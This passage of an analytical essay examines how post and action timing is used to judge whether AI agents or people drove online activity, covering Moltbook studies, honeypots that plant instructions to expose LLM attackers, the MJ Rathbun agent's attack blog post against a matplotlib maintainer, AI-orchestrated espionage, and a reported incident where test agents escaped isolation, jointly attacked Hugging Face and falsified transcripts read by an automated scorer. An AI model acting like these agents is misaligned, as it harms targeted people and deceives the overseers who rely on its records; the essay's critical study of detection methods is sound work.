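Palisade Research calls the three attacks "confirmed", which is too strong because the researchers knew the true identities only in their own trials before the launch. Nobody has checked who was behind the attacks. A sensible answer and a fast response together are still good evidence that a language model was involved, but a person may have chosen the target and told the agent to attack it.

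The small numbers don't show that AI attackers were rare, because an agent that ignored the planted instruction would look like a script. The time limit is also out of date for many newer models. At 50 tokens a second, an agent that writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each command takes at least ten seconds per command, and the honeypot would group it with people.

Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues report that developers increasingly train and build agents to resist planted instructions. The researchers' newer honeypots therefore make behaviour that helps to identify the model a normal part of getting what the attacker wants. For example, a server might require a written description of a change before releasing a password, because the wording helps to identify the model.

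In some tests, the server deliberately delays its response and records when the attacker gives up, which reveals the time limit in the program that runs the agent. The server can also check whether the program makes several requests at once or waits for each to finish. Together with a test of how the program hides passwords from the model, these checks identified the right program out of four in 92% of runs.

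This kind of time limit doesn't depend on how fast the model writes, so it should remain useful as models get faster. But an operator who knows about the test may be able to change the limit, and a program outside the four might have the same limit.

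## Studies of AI agents on Moltbook and in online markets

Every account on Moltbook was supposed to belong to an AI agent, so researchers mainly wanted to know whether an agent was acting by itself or because a person had prompted it, rather than whether the account was automated.

Moltbook works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities. People can register agents and watch them, but only agents are supposed to post. Within days of its launch in late January 2026, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Many commentators took this as a sign that AI agents had developed ideas of their own.

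Li explains why others were suspicious of posts on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, and learned from it that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the same flaw let people post as any agent. A post about machine consciousness could therefore come from an unattended agent, an agent whose owner had asked for it, or a person with no agent at all.

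### The heartbeat test

Li tried to use timing to distinguish agents posting on their own from agents prompted by their owners. In its first days, Moltbook told agents to check the site every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should then post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who tells it to post something right away breaks the pattern. Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between each account's posts, after dropping gaps of less than a second as probable duplicates.

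The data cover 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts up to 10 February. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts that Li required.

| CoV | Accounts | Share | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1 to 2 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

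By this interpretation, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. But Li did not know how any of the accounts were actually run, so the interpretation needed other evidence to support it.

Li first compared the timing with what the accounts wrote and who owned them. The content markers included advertising, phrases that suggest a completed task, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. The ownership data described the Twitter account linked to each agent, including its number of followers. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), was 0.04 for both.

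The timing measure failed the comparison that Li had introduced as a check on it. Li concludes that timing, content and ownership reflect different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner could schedule advertisements and prompt philosophical posts by hand, but the result would be the same if timing had nothing to do with human involvement.

Li also grouped posts by meaning and found that some clusters of spam came entirely from accounts with irregular timing. One cluster contained 118 identical posts offering "Karma for Karma". This is weak evidence of human prompting, because a simple script can also post the same message repeatedly at irregular intervals.

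### Accounts that look regular by chance

Some accounts will have a low CoV by luck, and Li doesn't estimate how many. The first section put the chance at about one in five for an account with random timing and only five posts, which leave four gaps. That figure comes from the following calculation:

1. Suppose the account posts purely at random. Divide each of the four gaps by their total, which gives four shares that add up to 1.
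2. Under random timing, every possible set of shares is equally likely. Because the shares must add up to 1, the possible sets form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Its volume is 1/3.
3. At the centre of the tetrahedron, all four gaps are equal and the CoV is 0. Everywhere else, the CoV is twice the distance from the centre.
4. A CoV below 0.5 therefore means a distance below 1/4. The points that close to the centre form a sphere with a volume of (4/3) × π × (1/4)³ = π/48.
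5. The sphere takes up (π/48) / (1/3) = π/16 of the tetrahedron, or 19.6%.

The figure falls to 13% if the standard deviation uses the sample formula, which divides by n − 1. Li doesn't specify the formula, and the analysis used two software packages, NumPy and pandas, that have different defaults.

The problem shrinks quickly as records get longer. With ten gaps, only about 2% of accounts that post at random have a CoV below 0.5 under the formula that divides by n. Li doesn't report how many accounts had only a few posts, so it is unclear how much of the 15.3% is due to chance. If 3,000 of the accounts had exactly five posts and posted at random, about 590 of them would be among the 1,510 accounts classed as autonomous.

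Short records appear to have affected the results. When Li extended the observation period from ten days to fourteen, the longer records alone lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, because some accounts that had looked regular turned out not to be. New accounts almost offset this drop. Of the 629 accounts first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the added days. Li suggests that their owners had abandoned them, which is plausible, but there was no later activity to confirm their classification.

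### The outage

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. The security breach forced Moltbook offline, and the site reset every agent's login token before it returned, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If the CoV separates autonomous agents from human-influenced ones, the two groups might return at different times.

Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But Li also says that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people did because they needed no reconfiguration, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% on 3–6 February. The outage isn't a real test if either order of return counts as support.

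The other details don't fit together either:

- The 36.9% used for comparison doesn't match the 54.8% of accounts that Li classes as irregular in the full data.
- Li describes the outage as lasting 44 hours but dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. A start on 1 February, a date the paper mentions once, would give 44.
- Li counts 101 comments by four accounts on 2 February, when the site was offline according to either version. Lewis also cites Moltbook posts from that day.

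The outage may also have created the pattern it was supposed to test. The method, as described, doesn't exclude the outage from the gaps between an account's posts. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour outage and ten times after it. It has 18 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, so its CoV is 1.46 and the method classifies it as human-influenced. Any agent with five or more posts on an exact four-hour schedule, active on both sides of the outage, would have a CoV above 1 within the fourteen days of data.

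This could explain both conflicting results. Many accounts that posted soon after the restart had probably also posted before the shutdown, so their full records included the long gap and looked irregular. But when Li calculated the CoV for 3–6 February separately, the gap mostly fell outside that period, and the same accounts could look regular. Ruling this out would require repeating the analysis without the outage gap.

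### The wrong rhythm

The accounts classed as autonomous also posted too often for agents that wake every four hours and post once each time. Such an agent can make at most six posts a day, but the median for these accounts was 11.3, or about one every two hours. An agent could post twice each time it woke, but then very short gaps would alternate with long ones and its CoV would be close to 1. Most accounts in the autonomous group were therefore not following the schedule the method is based on.

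The schedule changed during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues dated the changes using 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. On 5 February, the site shortened the interval from several hours to 30 minutes. Suppose an agent posts every time it wakes, and spends five days on a four-hour schedule and then five on the 30-minute one. It would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 of half an hour. The coefficient of variation (CoV) of these gaps is 1.24, which Li would read as human influence even though the owner did not intervene.

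Even if its schedule never changes, an agent that wakes at regular intervals but posts on only a random share of its wakings will have a CoV below the 0.5 cut-off over a long record only if it posts on more than three-quarters of them. An agent that often finds nothing worth posting will therefore usually end up in the unclear group.

Li acknowledges that the study took less than three weeks from data collection to manuscript, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Li recommends experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. Such experiments would be the right way to test whether the cut-offs work.

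### Where the viral posts came from

The most widely reported result was that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. For each theme, Li searched for keywords and examined the first account to use one. The accounts that started the consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency themes each had a CoV above 1. The account that started the anti-human theme had a CoV of 0.88, in the unclear range. Li could not classify the other two accounts by timing.

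This result is about what one would expect even if human prompting had nothing to do with which accounts started viral themes. Only 15.3% of accounts counted as autonomous, so four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time, or 68% of the time at the 9.2% share that Li reports for the days before the shutdown.

Li also treated a theme as probably human in origin if its share of posts fell by more than half after the restart. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, so Li put it in this category even though the timing of its originator's activity was unclear. References to "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, but Li attributed this to a disruption to Moltbook's own suggestions, which included the phrase. Either theme could also have become less common because interest faded or because thousands of new accounts joined with other interests.

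The account that started the consciousness theme may show how irregular posting can mislead. Li identifies its first post as a discussion of "error correction" in several fields. Lewis describes an agent called Dominus, possibly the same account, that posted on the same subject at about the same time. On the night of 28 January, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If the two are the same, Li classed the account as human-influenced even though software was clearly submitting its comments. Both could be true, since an owner might prompt the posts and leave the comments to the agent.

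Better evidence that people were behind some of the viral material comes from tracing screenshots rather than from timing. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most popular screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's evidence of coordinated commenting is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of those collected in the first part of the study. They posted almost all of their comments with readable timestamps on 5 February. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

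These accounts commented on new posts about 12 minutes after they appeared, on average. If two of them had reacted independently, with random delays averaging 12 minutes, the median gap between their comments would have been about eight minutes. A gap of 12 seconds suggests that one program was commenting from several accounts, or that several programs were using the same list of posts.

Li concludes that one person controlled the accounts. However, the accounts' comments varied more in meaning than those of ordinary accounts, and Li concedes that this could mean either several operators or one operator using varied prompts. The timing shows that the accounts were coordinated, but not who or what decided to flood the site.

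Ownership records can't rule out bot farms on Moltbook, because an operator could register every agent with a different Twitter account. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms after finding that 99.99% of the 106,916 Twitter accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent each. But almost a third of the owners' accounts that Li examined had no followers, so many might have existed only to register an agent.

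According to Li, the four accounts later switched from 12-second gaps to batches of comments less than a second apart. They then went quiet, and their share of comments fell to 0.5%. The change may be smaller than it seems, because the 12 seconds separated comments by different accounts on the same post, while the later figure seems to describe consecutive comments anywhere on the site. On 5 February, the four accounts together averaged a comment every 0.73 seconds, so gaps of less than a second between consecutive comments must already have been common.

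Another account, FiverrClawOfficial, posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart. Li interprets this regular timing as a sign of a rate-limited script, but interprets regular timing between posts as a sign of an autonomous agent, even though a script could produce either pattern.

### Irregular timing as evidence of automation

Zerhoudi and colleagues found even more irregular timing than Li did and drew the opposite conclusion. They studied the 100 most active accounts still posting or commenting near the end of a 40-day period, and 99 had irregular timing. Of the 545,833 gaps between the accounts' actions, 26.1% were shorter than a second. The busiest account took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers took this as proof of automation.

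The disagreement is partly about which actions to count. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, publishes one post and then submits nine comments two seconds apart. The gaps between its posts are all equal, so their CoV is 0 and Li would call the agent autonomous. If the comments count too, each cycle has nine gaps of two seconds and one of nearly four hours, so the CoV is about 3 and Zerhoudi and colleagues would call the same agent irregular.

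Li asks whether a person prompted the agent, while Zerhoudi and colleagues ask whether software carried out the actions. Both interpretations could be correct if an owner comes home at 21:40 and tells an agent to answer everyone in a discussion, because the person decides when the burst starts and software submits the replies.

Other researchers have also disagreed about what irregular or clustered timing means:

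| Study | Actions counted | Reading of irregular or clustered timing |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Posts | A person is prompting the agent |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Posts and comments | Software is acting |
| Luo and colleagues | Posts | A person may control the account |
| Mehta and Deshkumar | Job offers | Software is acting, possibly without a person |

In the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, the evidence of automation comes from the very short gaps between actions, because a high coefficient of variation (CoV) is also common among people. More than half of the busiest account's gaps were shorter than a second. If it had acted at random times throughout the 40 days, less than 2% would have been that short.

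Such short gaps don't rule out agents that read before they respond, although the researchers suggest they do. A timestamp shows only when a comment reached the site, and an agent can prepare 20 replies over several minutes and submit them all at once.

Their test for random timing is also weaker than it looks, because it compares the combined gaps of all 100 accounts with a single exponential distribution. Accounts with different average speeds would fail this test even if each one acted at random. If half the gaps come from random accounts averaging one action a minute and half from random accounts averaging one every 100 minutes, the combined CoV is 1.7 rather than 1. The 100 accounts are the most extreme of more than 120,000, so they are poor evidence about a typical agent.

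Changes to Moltbook's instructions provided a better natural experiment than the outage. Around 1 March, the site rewrote its heartbeat file to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. Someone writing posts by hand would have little reason to read that file, so the drop suggests that agents following instructions produced much of the content.

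This evidence is also limited because the researchers had only four days of data after the change, and the new file altered several instructions at once. They also couldn't tell from daily totals which accounts responded. Following individual accounts through such a change would be more useful, particularly if Moltbook gave the new instruction to only some agents.

A strict limit is less informative, because it restricts people and software alike. On 8 February, Moltbook capped what agents could do in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4, but that drop is not evidence of who ran the accounts.

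### Comments that nobody could have typed

Lewis agrees with Li that regular timing is good evidence of automation across a large number of accounts, and thinks it can be conclusive. But Lewis rejects the inference that irregular timing indicates a human author, because many things besides a person can disturb an agent's schedule.

Lewis looked at whether anyone could have written the comments in the time available, rather than at how regular their timing was. The dataset contained 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments, with timestamps precise to a fraction of a second. One agent, eudaemon_0, made 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 19% of the gaps between them were shorter than a second. Two of its comments, 704 and 763 characters long, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart.

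Text prepared in advance could explain such a pair, so the replies of an agent called void_watcher are more convincing. Three other agents commented on one of its posts, and about three minutes later it answered all three within 1.1 seconds. Each answer addressed what the other agent had written, so nobody could have prepared it before the comment appeared. Three minutes is very little time for a person to write three detailed answers and arrange for software to send them together.

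These gaps don't measure how fast a language model writes. At the previous section's example speed of 50 tokens a second, a model would need about three seconds to write the 601-character comment that Dominus published after 0.43 seconds. The agent probably wrote several comments before sending them, or wrote them in parallel.

Lewis concludes that the timing rules out a human "puppeteer". The timing does rule out a person typing and submitting each comment by hand, but an owner could still have told void_watcher to answer everyone. The account made 32 of its 34 recorded posts and comments within a single 8.3-hour period, which fits either an agent running through a batch of tasks or an owner trying out a new agent for an evening.

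Unlike the CoV, this approach can identify automation from a few actions, provided they are close together and the text responds to something recent. It cannot identify an agent that waits several minutes between comments.

### Timing as a check on other results

Luo and colleagues found that agents resembled their owners in what they wrote about and how they wrote. This resemblance would be trivial if the owners were secretly writing the posts, so the researchers used activity timing to look for signs that the agents were operating on their own.

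The researchers first counted posts by hour of the day. The distribution was almost even, with an entropy of 0.984 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. Posts made between midnight and 8 a.m. Eastern time were 26.9% of the total, compared with 33.3% if posts were spread evenly. The researchers took these results as evidence that agents were working around the clock.

But, as with Wikipedia's language editions, activity totaled across time zones can look steady around the clock even if everyone sleeps at night. Three equal groups of people living eight hours apart, each posting evenly for 16 hours a day, would together score a perfect 1. Near the top of the scale, large differences in activity also produce only small differences in score. A single person who posts evenly for 16 hours and never during the other eight scores 0.87.

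The researchers also found that gaps clustered around 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default heartbeat. But Moltbook nominally allowed only one post every 30 minutes, so people who posted again as soon as the limit allowed would produce the same cluster.

The researchers then repeated their analysis without suspicious agents. One test excluded 942 agents that showed at least three of four warning signs, such as few posts at night or very long inactive periods. The other excluded 2,142 agents with a CoV above 1. Of the 37 features on which agents had resembled their owners, 36 remained significant after the first test and 32 after the second.

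This is reassuring about the agents that the tests could flag, but the CoV test could not flag most of the others. The median agent in the sample had only two posts, so there was a single gap between posts, and the CoV of a single gap is always 0 or undefined. At least half of the agents would therefore have passed even if their owners had written every post.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe which agents were autonomous and which were controlled by people. They also split the sample in half by each of 18 indicators, including daily rhythm, posting volume and regularity. In every half, 26 to 36 of the 43 features tested showed a significant resemblance. This is good evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one definition of suspicious timing, but it doesn't show that the agents were autonomous.

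### Agents that hire people

On Moltbook, researchers had to infer from timing whether software was involved. The marketplace that Mehta and Deshkumar studied, RentAHuman.ai, recorded part of the answer. It opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could pay people for tasks such as making a delivery or following an account on social media. Each job offer carried an identifier that showed how the poster had connected:

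| Connection | Job offers | Distinct identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to tools | 47 | 10 |
| Access key for software | 52 | 18 |
| Website | 204 | Not given |

The server assigned these identifiers according to the type of login, so a poster couldn't just choose a different label. The marketplace also had a field for the type of poster, but it was almost useless because it contained "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 that came through the two software channels.

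Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for signs that software had produced the offers in the two software channels. They found bursts of offers, the same templates on different accounts, and offers set up to send results directly to another program. They consider the bursts and templates consistent with autonomous operation, but a person may still have been directing the software.

The bursts are weaker evidence of automation than the identifiers, since a person can also submit several prepared offers in a row. In this small sample, the 99 offers came from only 28 identifiers, so a few busy operators could have produced most of the bursts.

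A burst of job posts also does not show that an agent decided to hire anyone. A business owner with 20 similar jobs to fill could write a template, load the details into a script and post them all within minutes. An agent could produce the same burst after dividing a large task into 20 parts by itself. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, that advertised parts of a larger task, but they could not rule out that a person was behind it.

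Login records are more useful than timing gaps for finding software on this marketplace. A program that controls an ordinary browser would receive the same type of identifier as a person, so timing could still help with the 204 offers made through the website. For the same reason, Mehta and Deshkumar treat their estimate that 32.7% of offers came from software as a minimum.

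## Single cases investigated through their activity logs

The Moltbook researchers studied thousands of accounts but couldn't check their conclusions about any individual account. Someone investigating a single account can follow every public action, read the conversation around it and perhaps hear from the operator. The best-documented investigation of this kind began in February 2026 and concerned MJ Rathbun, an account on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code.

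### A rejected contribution

MJ Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent that submitted a small change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The change cut the time for one operation by 36%. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The account then published a 1,100-word blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it under the rejected change.

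Many readers doubted that the agent had done this by itself. The software developer Willison (2026) thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do, but pointed out that an owner could easily prompt an agent to do it while staying in full control.

According to *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, two hours passed between the submission and the public attack. In that time, the account searched Shambaugh's earlier contributions, found a similar speed-up that the project had accepted, and wrote and published the attack. It also deleted and reposted its comment because the first link was wrong.

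In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh argues that a person could not have done this much research and writing by hand so quickly. The two hours alone don't prove that, because someone typing 40 words a minute could type two 1,000-word posts in 50 minutes and have more than an hour left for the research.

The blog's timestamps are of little help. *Two Hours of War* is timestamped exactly midnight, which is probably the default for posts with a date but no time. Another post, *Afternoon Ops* (Rathbun, 2026), is timestamped 11:37 p.m. despite its title. GitHub's record of the account's actions is more useful because GitHub's servers set the times.

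### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh asked readers for statistics on when the account was active. Robert Lehmann responded with a spreadsheet and a method, which Shambaugh used to collect and publish a fuller record. This record showed activity at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took the record as good evidence that the agent "was acting autonomously at the time".

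The record makes it very unlikely that one person operated the account by hand, since they would have had to work through three nights. But an operator who slept eight hours a night would still have been awake for 35 of the 59 hours, and the attack took only an hour or two. Software could have kept the account busy during the 24 hours of sleep, so the log would look continuous even if the operator gave instructions all day.

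Eight hours after a Tuesday evening start is early Wednesday morning, when the operator might have been asleep. That depends on the operator's time zone, which isn't public. If the log used Universal Time, for example, 3 a.m. on Wednesday was 10 p.m. on Tuesday in New York.

Somebody may also have stepped in during the 59 hours. Rathbun reported in *Afternoon Ops*, a post dated Wednesday, that GitHub's command-line program was logged out and the agent couldn't submit code until it logged in again. Activity on GitHub nevertheless continued until Friday. Logging in again often requires a person to confirm it in a browser, although a stored access key can also work. The agent may also have misreported the problem, and some form of access still worked, because the post reached a site hosted by GitHub.

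Shambaugh later gave odds for three explanations. The table adds what each would lead one to expect in the GitHub log.

| Explanation | Expected activity | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked without instruction or approval | Continuous | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | Continuous | 20% |
| A person posed as an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand | Breaks for sleep | 5% |

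The log is strong evidence against the third explanation but doesn't distinguish between the first two. Even if another 59 hours of continuous activity ruled out the third completely, the ratio between the first two would stay at 75 to 20, and the chance that the agent acted without direction would rise only to 75/95, or 79%.

By March, Shambaugh was describing the log more cautiously. Shambaugh told Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time, but clearly not all of it. The log supports this, but it doesn't show whether anyone steered the attack.

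### The operator's version

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to create "cron" reminders, which start tasks at set times, for almost everything it did, including checking for mentions of its name, finding projects and submitting code. Such a schedule would explain the regular activity at night.

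The operator said that their messages were mostly five to ten words long, and that they neither ordered the attack nor read the post before it appeared. After hearing about the negative reaction, they told the agent only to "act more professional". One sentence of the denial, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is an admission as written, but Shambaugh reasonably treats it as a denial with a missing "not".

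Even if the operator's account is true, it is unclear how autonomous the attack was. When the agent told the operator about a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". If the operator sent such a message after Shambaugh's rejection, a person prompted the response but the agent chose to make it an attack. The attack would then be only partly autonomous, and GitHub's log would not show the message.

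Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* also suspected human direction, because the blog had published what looked like a template before the attack, with blanks for the topic and the "key insight". Gizmodo inferred that someone had directed the agent to churn out exaggerated posts. The operator later confirmed telling it to blog frequently, but that is different from telling it to attack Shambaugh.

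A line in the agent's personality file with instructions to push back and not "stand down" could also have encouraged the attack. Both the operator and the agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line had appeared. A dated history of the file, which Shambaugh had asked to see, would have helped show who wrote the line.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Any record there of messages between the operator and the agent, which might have settled the question, is probably gone. The operator's ability to post on the blog shows that they had access to it, but not that their story is true, and they had an obvious reason to play down their role.

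The agent's statements don't supply the missing information. In one comment, it said that the operator's instruction not to waste time arguing came only after the attack, which supports the operator's version. But it also said that it had deployed itself and given itself this instruction. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it, though the later list of evidence for autonomy includes the agent's comments about when the instruction came.

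Most of the case for autonomy therefore rests on evidence other than timing. The agent published an apology and didn't attack anyone else, which would be odd if the operator wanted to provoke people. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which fits an unsupervised blog. I don't consider either conclusive, and neither does Shambaugh, who leaves a one-in-four chance that a person was more closely involved.

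### Borrowed daily rhythms

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, but the result was of little use. Much of the activity was a response to other people, so Shambaugh thought the plot mostly reflected when GitHub users in the United States were active.

This can happen to any agent that mainly reacts. Suppose an agent is available around the clock, answers every message, and starts one task of its own every two hours.

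| | Day (16 hours) | Night (8 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 48 | 2 |
| Replies sent | 48 | 2 |
| Tasks the agent starts | 8 | 4 |
| Actions per hour | 3.5 | 0.75 |

The agent's activity falls by almost 80% at night, although its own behaviour is the same at all hours. An analyst could mistake it for a person who sleeps normally. If its operator lived in Tokyo and the people writing to it lived in California, the analyst would also place the account in California's time zone instead of Tokyo's.

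Gaps between actions can mislead in the same way, as they did with the responder bots in Yahoo's chat rooms.

An analyst can partly correct for this by separating replies from actions the agent started. In the example, the agent starts one task every two hours, day and night. The analyst can also compare replies with the messages that prompted them. This agent answers everything at any hour, whereas a person would leave most night-time messages until morning.

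The correction is harder for an agent like MJ Rathbun, because even the tasks it chose itself were often prompted by something a person did. An agent that looks for newly reported software bugs, for example, will find more of them when programmers are at work. The attack was also a reaction, and its timing, 8 hours into the log, depends partly on when Shambaugh rejected the change, so it reveals little about the agent's own schedule.

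### An espionage campaign

An AI company investigating misuse of its own model can read the instructions as well as the timestamps, which gives it a big advantage over Shambaugh. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the company's model Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

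Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times, it made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no person could have matched by hand. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a system to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take.

The request rate is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't show who made the decisions, since ordinary hacking tools also send many requests per second. Anthropic needed the content of the conversations to determine that.

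The percentage also depends on what counts as an action. If a person makes five decisions and an AI system carries out 5,000 steps, the AI has taken 99.9% of the actions, even though the person may have chosen every target and approved every break-in. A figure of 80% to 90% is therefore compatible with close human control over the most important decisions.

Outside researchers questioned the claim, as Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports. Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, complained that Anthropic's report contained no "indicators of compromise" and that the techniques it described were already widely available.

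Such indicators identify the tools or computers used in an attack. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these indicators so that other organisations can check whether the same attackers have targeted them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who summarised Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

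The critics were right that outsiders had little to check. But indicators of compromise would mainly have helped confirm that the attacks took place. To check how much the AI did by itself, outsiders would need a timestamped record of its actions and the operators' messages. Anthropic could remove victims' names and technical details from such a record and still show how long the AI worked between instructions.

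Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a similar division of work in later operations. AI carried out or coordinated most of them, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group had a system that automatically rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security software detected them, so the timestamps of those rebuilds would partly follow the defenders' activity.

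### Records that agents can alter

Even a complete internal record may not be fully reliable. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

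The transcripts gave the investigators much better evidence of autonomy than Shambaugh had. In them, agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Timestamps mainly helped to put events in order. The agents set up their main message board on 8 July, and the attack took off on 11 July.

Activity then fell sharply on 12 July because many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, for reasons METR doesn't know. The timing alone doesn't distinguish this from the agents losing interest or someone telling them to stop. The end of MJ Rathbun's 59-hour stretch is just as hard to interpret, since a usage limit, a technical fault or the operator could have caused it.

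Some agents had also learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These examples were small tests, but METR couldn't rule out more extensive changes that were harder to spot.

Timing could have exposed the falsified output in one of these tests. An agent appeared to run a command that should have printed a word and then paused. The transcript contained a different word, and the result came back immediately, because the command shown had never run. Checking how long each command took might catch a careless falsification like this, but an agent that could replace the output could probably add a delay as well.

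## How timing methods held up when operators adapted

A detector that works on one year's bots may not work on bots from a few years later, because operators change their software, staff and habits. Some make these changes to avoid detection, but a falling detection rate doesn't prove that they did. An operator may have switched tools for convenience, or the newer bots may include a kind that the detector's developers had never seen.

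### Russian trolls

Vesselkov and colleagues measured how the timing of posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency accounts changed from year to year. They calculated burstiness for each account that posted at least 30 Russian-language tweets in a year. At least 95% of the accounts had a burstiness below 0, which means they posted at more regular intervals than random timing would produce, but the accounts' timing became less regular over the years.

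| | Median B | Equivalent CoV |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2015 | −0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2016 | −0.36 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary Twitter users | 0.2 to 0.4 | 1.5 to 2.3 |

The change moved the typical account less than halfway toward an ordinary user's burstiness. Even in 2016, the typical account's CoV was below 0.5, Li's cut-off for regular timing on Moltbook.

The values are suspiciously low for accounts that stop posting at night. If an account posts 14 times at even intervals over 16 hours and then stops for eight, its CoV is about 1 and its B is about 0. Yet *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018) found that Russian trolls as a group followed a daily rhythm, with slightly less activity on Sundays. Either many accounts kept posting through the night or the calculation left out long gaps. The trend may still be real if the method was the same each year, but the comparison with ordinary users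 is less reliable.

The schedules suggest that the trend was not evasion. Gaps between tweets peaked at multiples of three minutes in 2014, 20 minutes in 2015, and mainly 30 minutes in 2016 and 2017. Someone trying to hide a schedule would be unlikely to choose another round number. The biggest change in burstiness also came between 2014 and 2015, well before Twitter published its list of troll accounts in 2017.

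Vesselkov and colleagues suggest that the trolls came to rely less on automation. They call the trolls "bot-assisted humans", partly because tweets that fit the 20-minute schedule rarely made up more than half of any account's output. In 2015, about 47% of the accounts had more than 20% of their gaps close to a multiple of 20 minutes, but this is weaker evidence of automation than it seems. If timing were uniform, an average of 20% of gaps would fall that close, and nearly half of the accounts would exceed that average by chance. The peaks in the combined data are much better evidence of automation.

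The software that the Russian trolls used also suggests a mixture of manual and automated posting. According to *Disinformation Warfare* (2018), about half of their tweets came from Twitter's ordinary website, and many of the rest came from services that post automatically. Retweets and tweets with links rose from about 20% of the trolls' Russian-language tweets in February 2014 to 94% in December 2015. A retweet depends on when someone else posts, so this shift alone could have made the timing less regular.

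The operators therefore seem more likely to have changed their tools and tasks, perhaps using less automation, than to have tried to defeat timing tests. Either way, the schedules were still visible in the gaps.

### Bots that passed as people one at a time

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) studied three groups of bots that looked much more convincing. One group had worked for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election, and the other two promoted a mobile app and products on Amazon. The election accounts had detailed profiles with stolen photos and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations, songs and videos a day. But whenever the candidate tweeted, all of them retweeted it within minutes.

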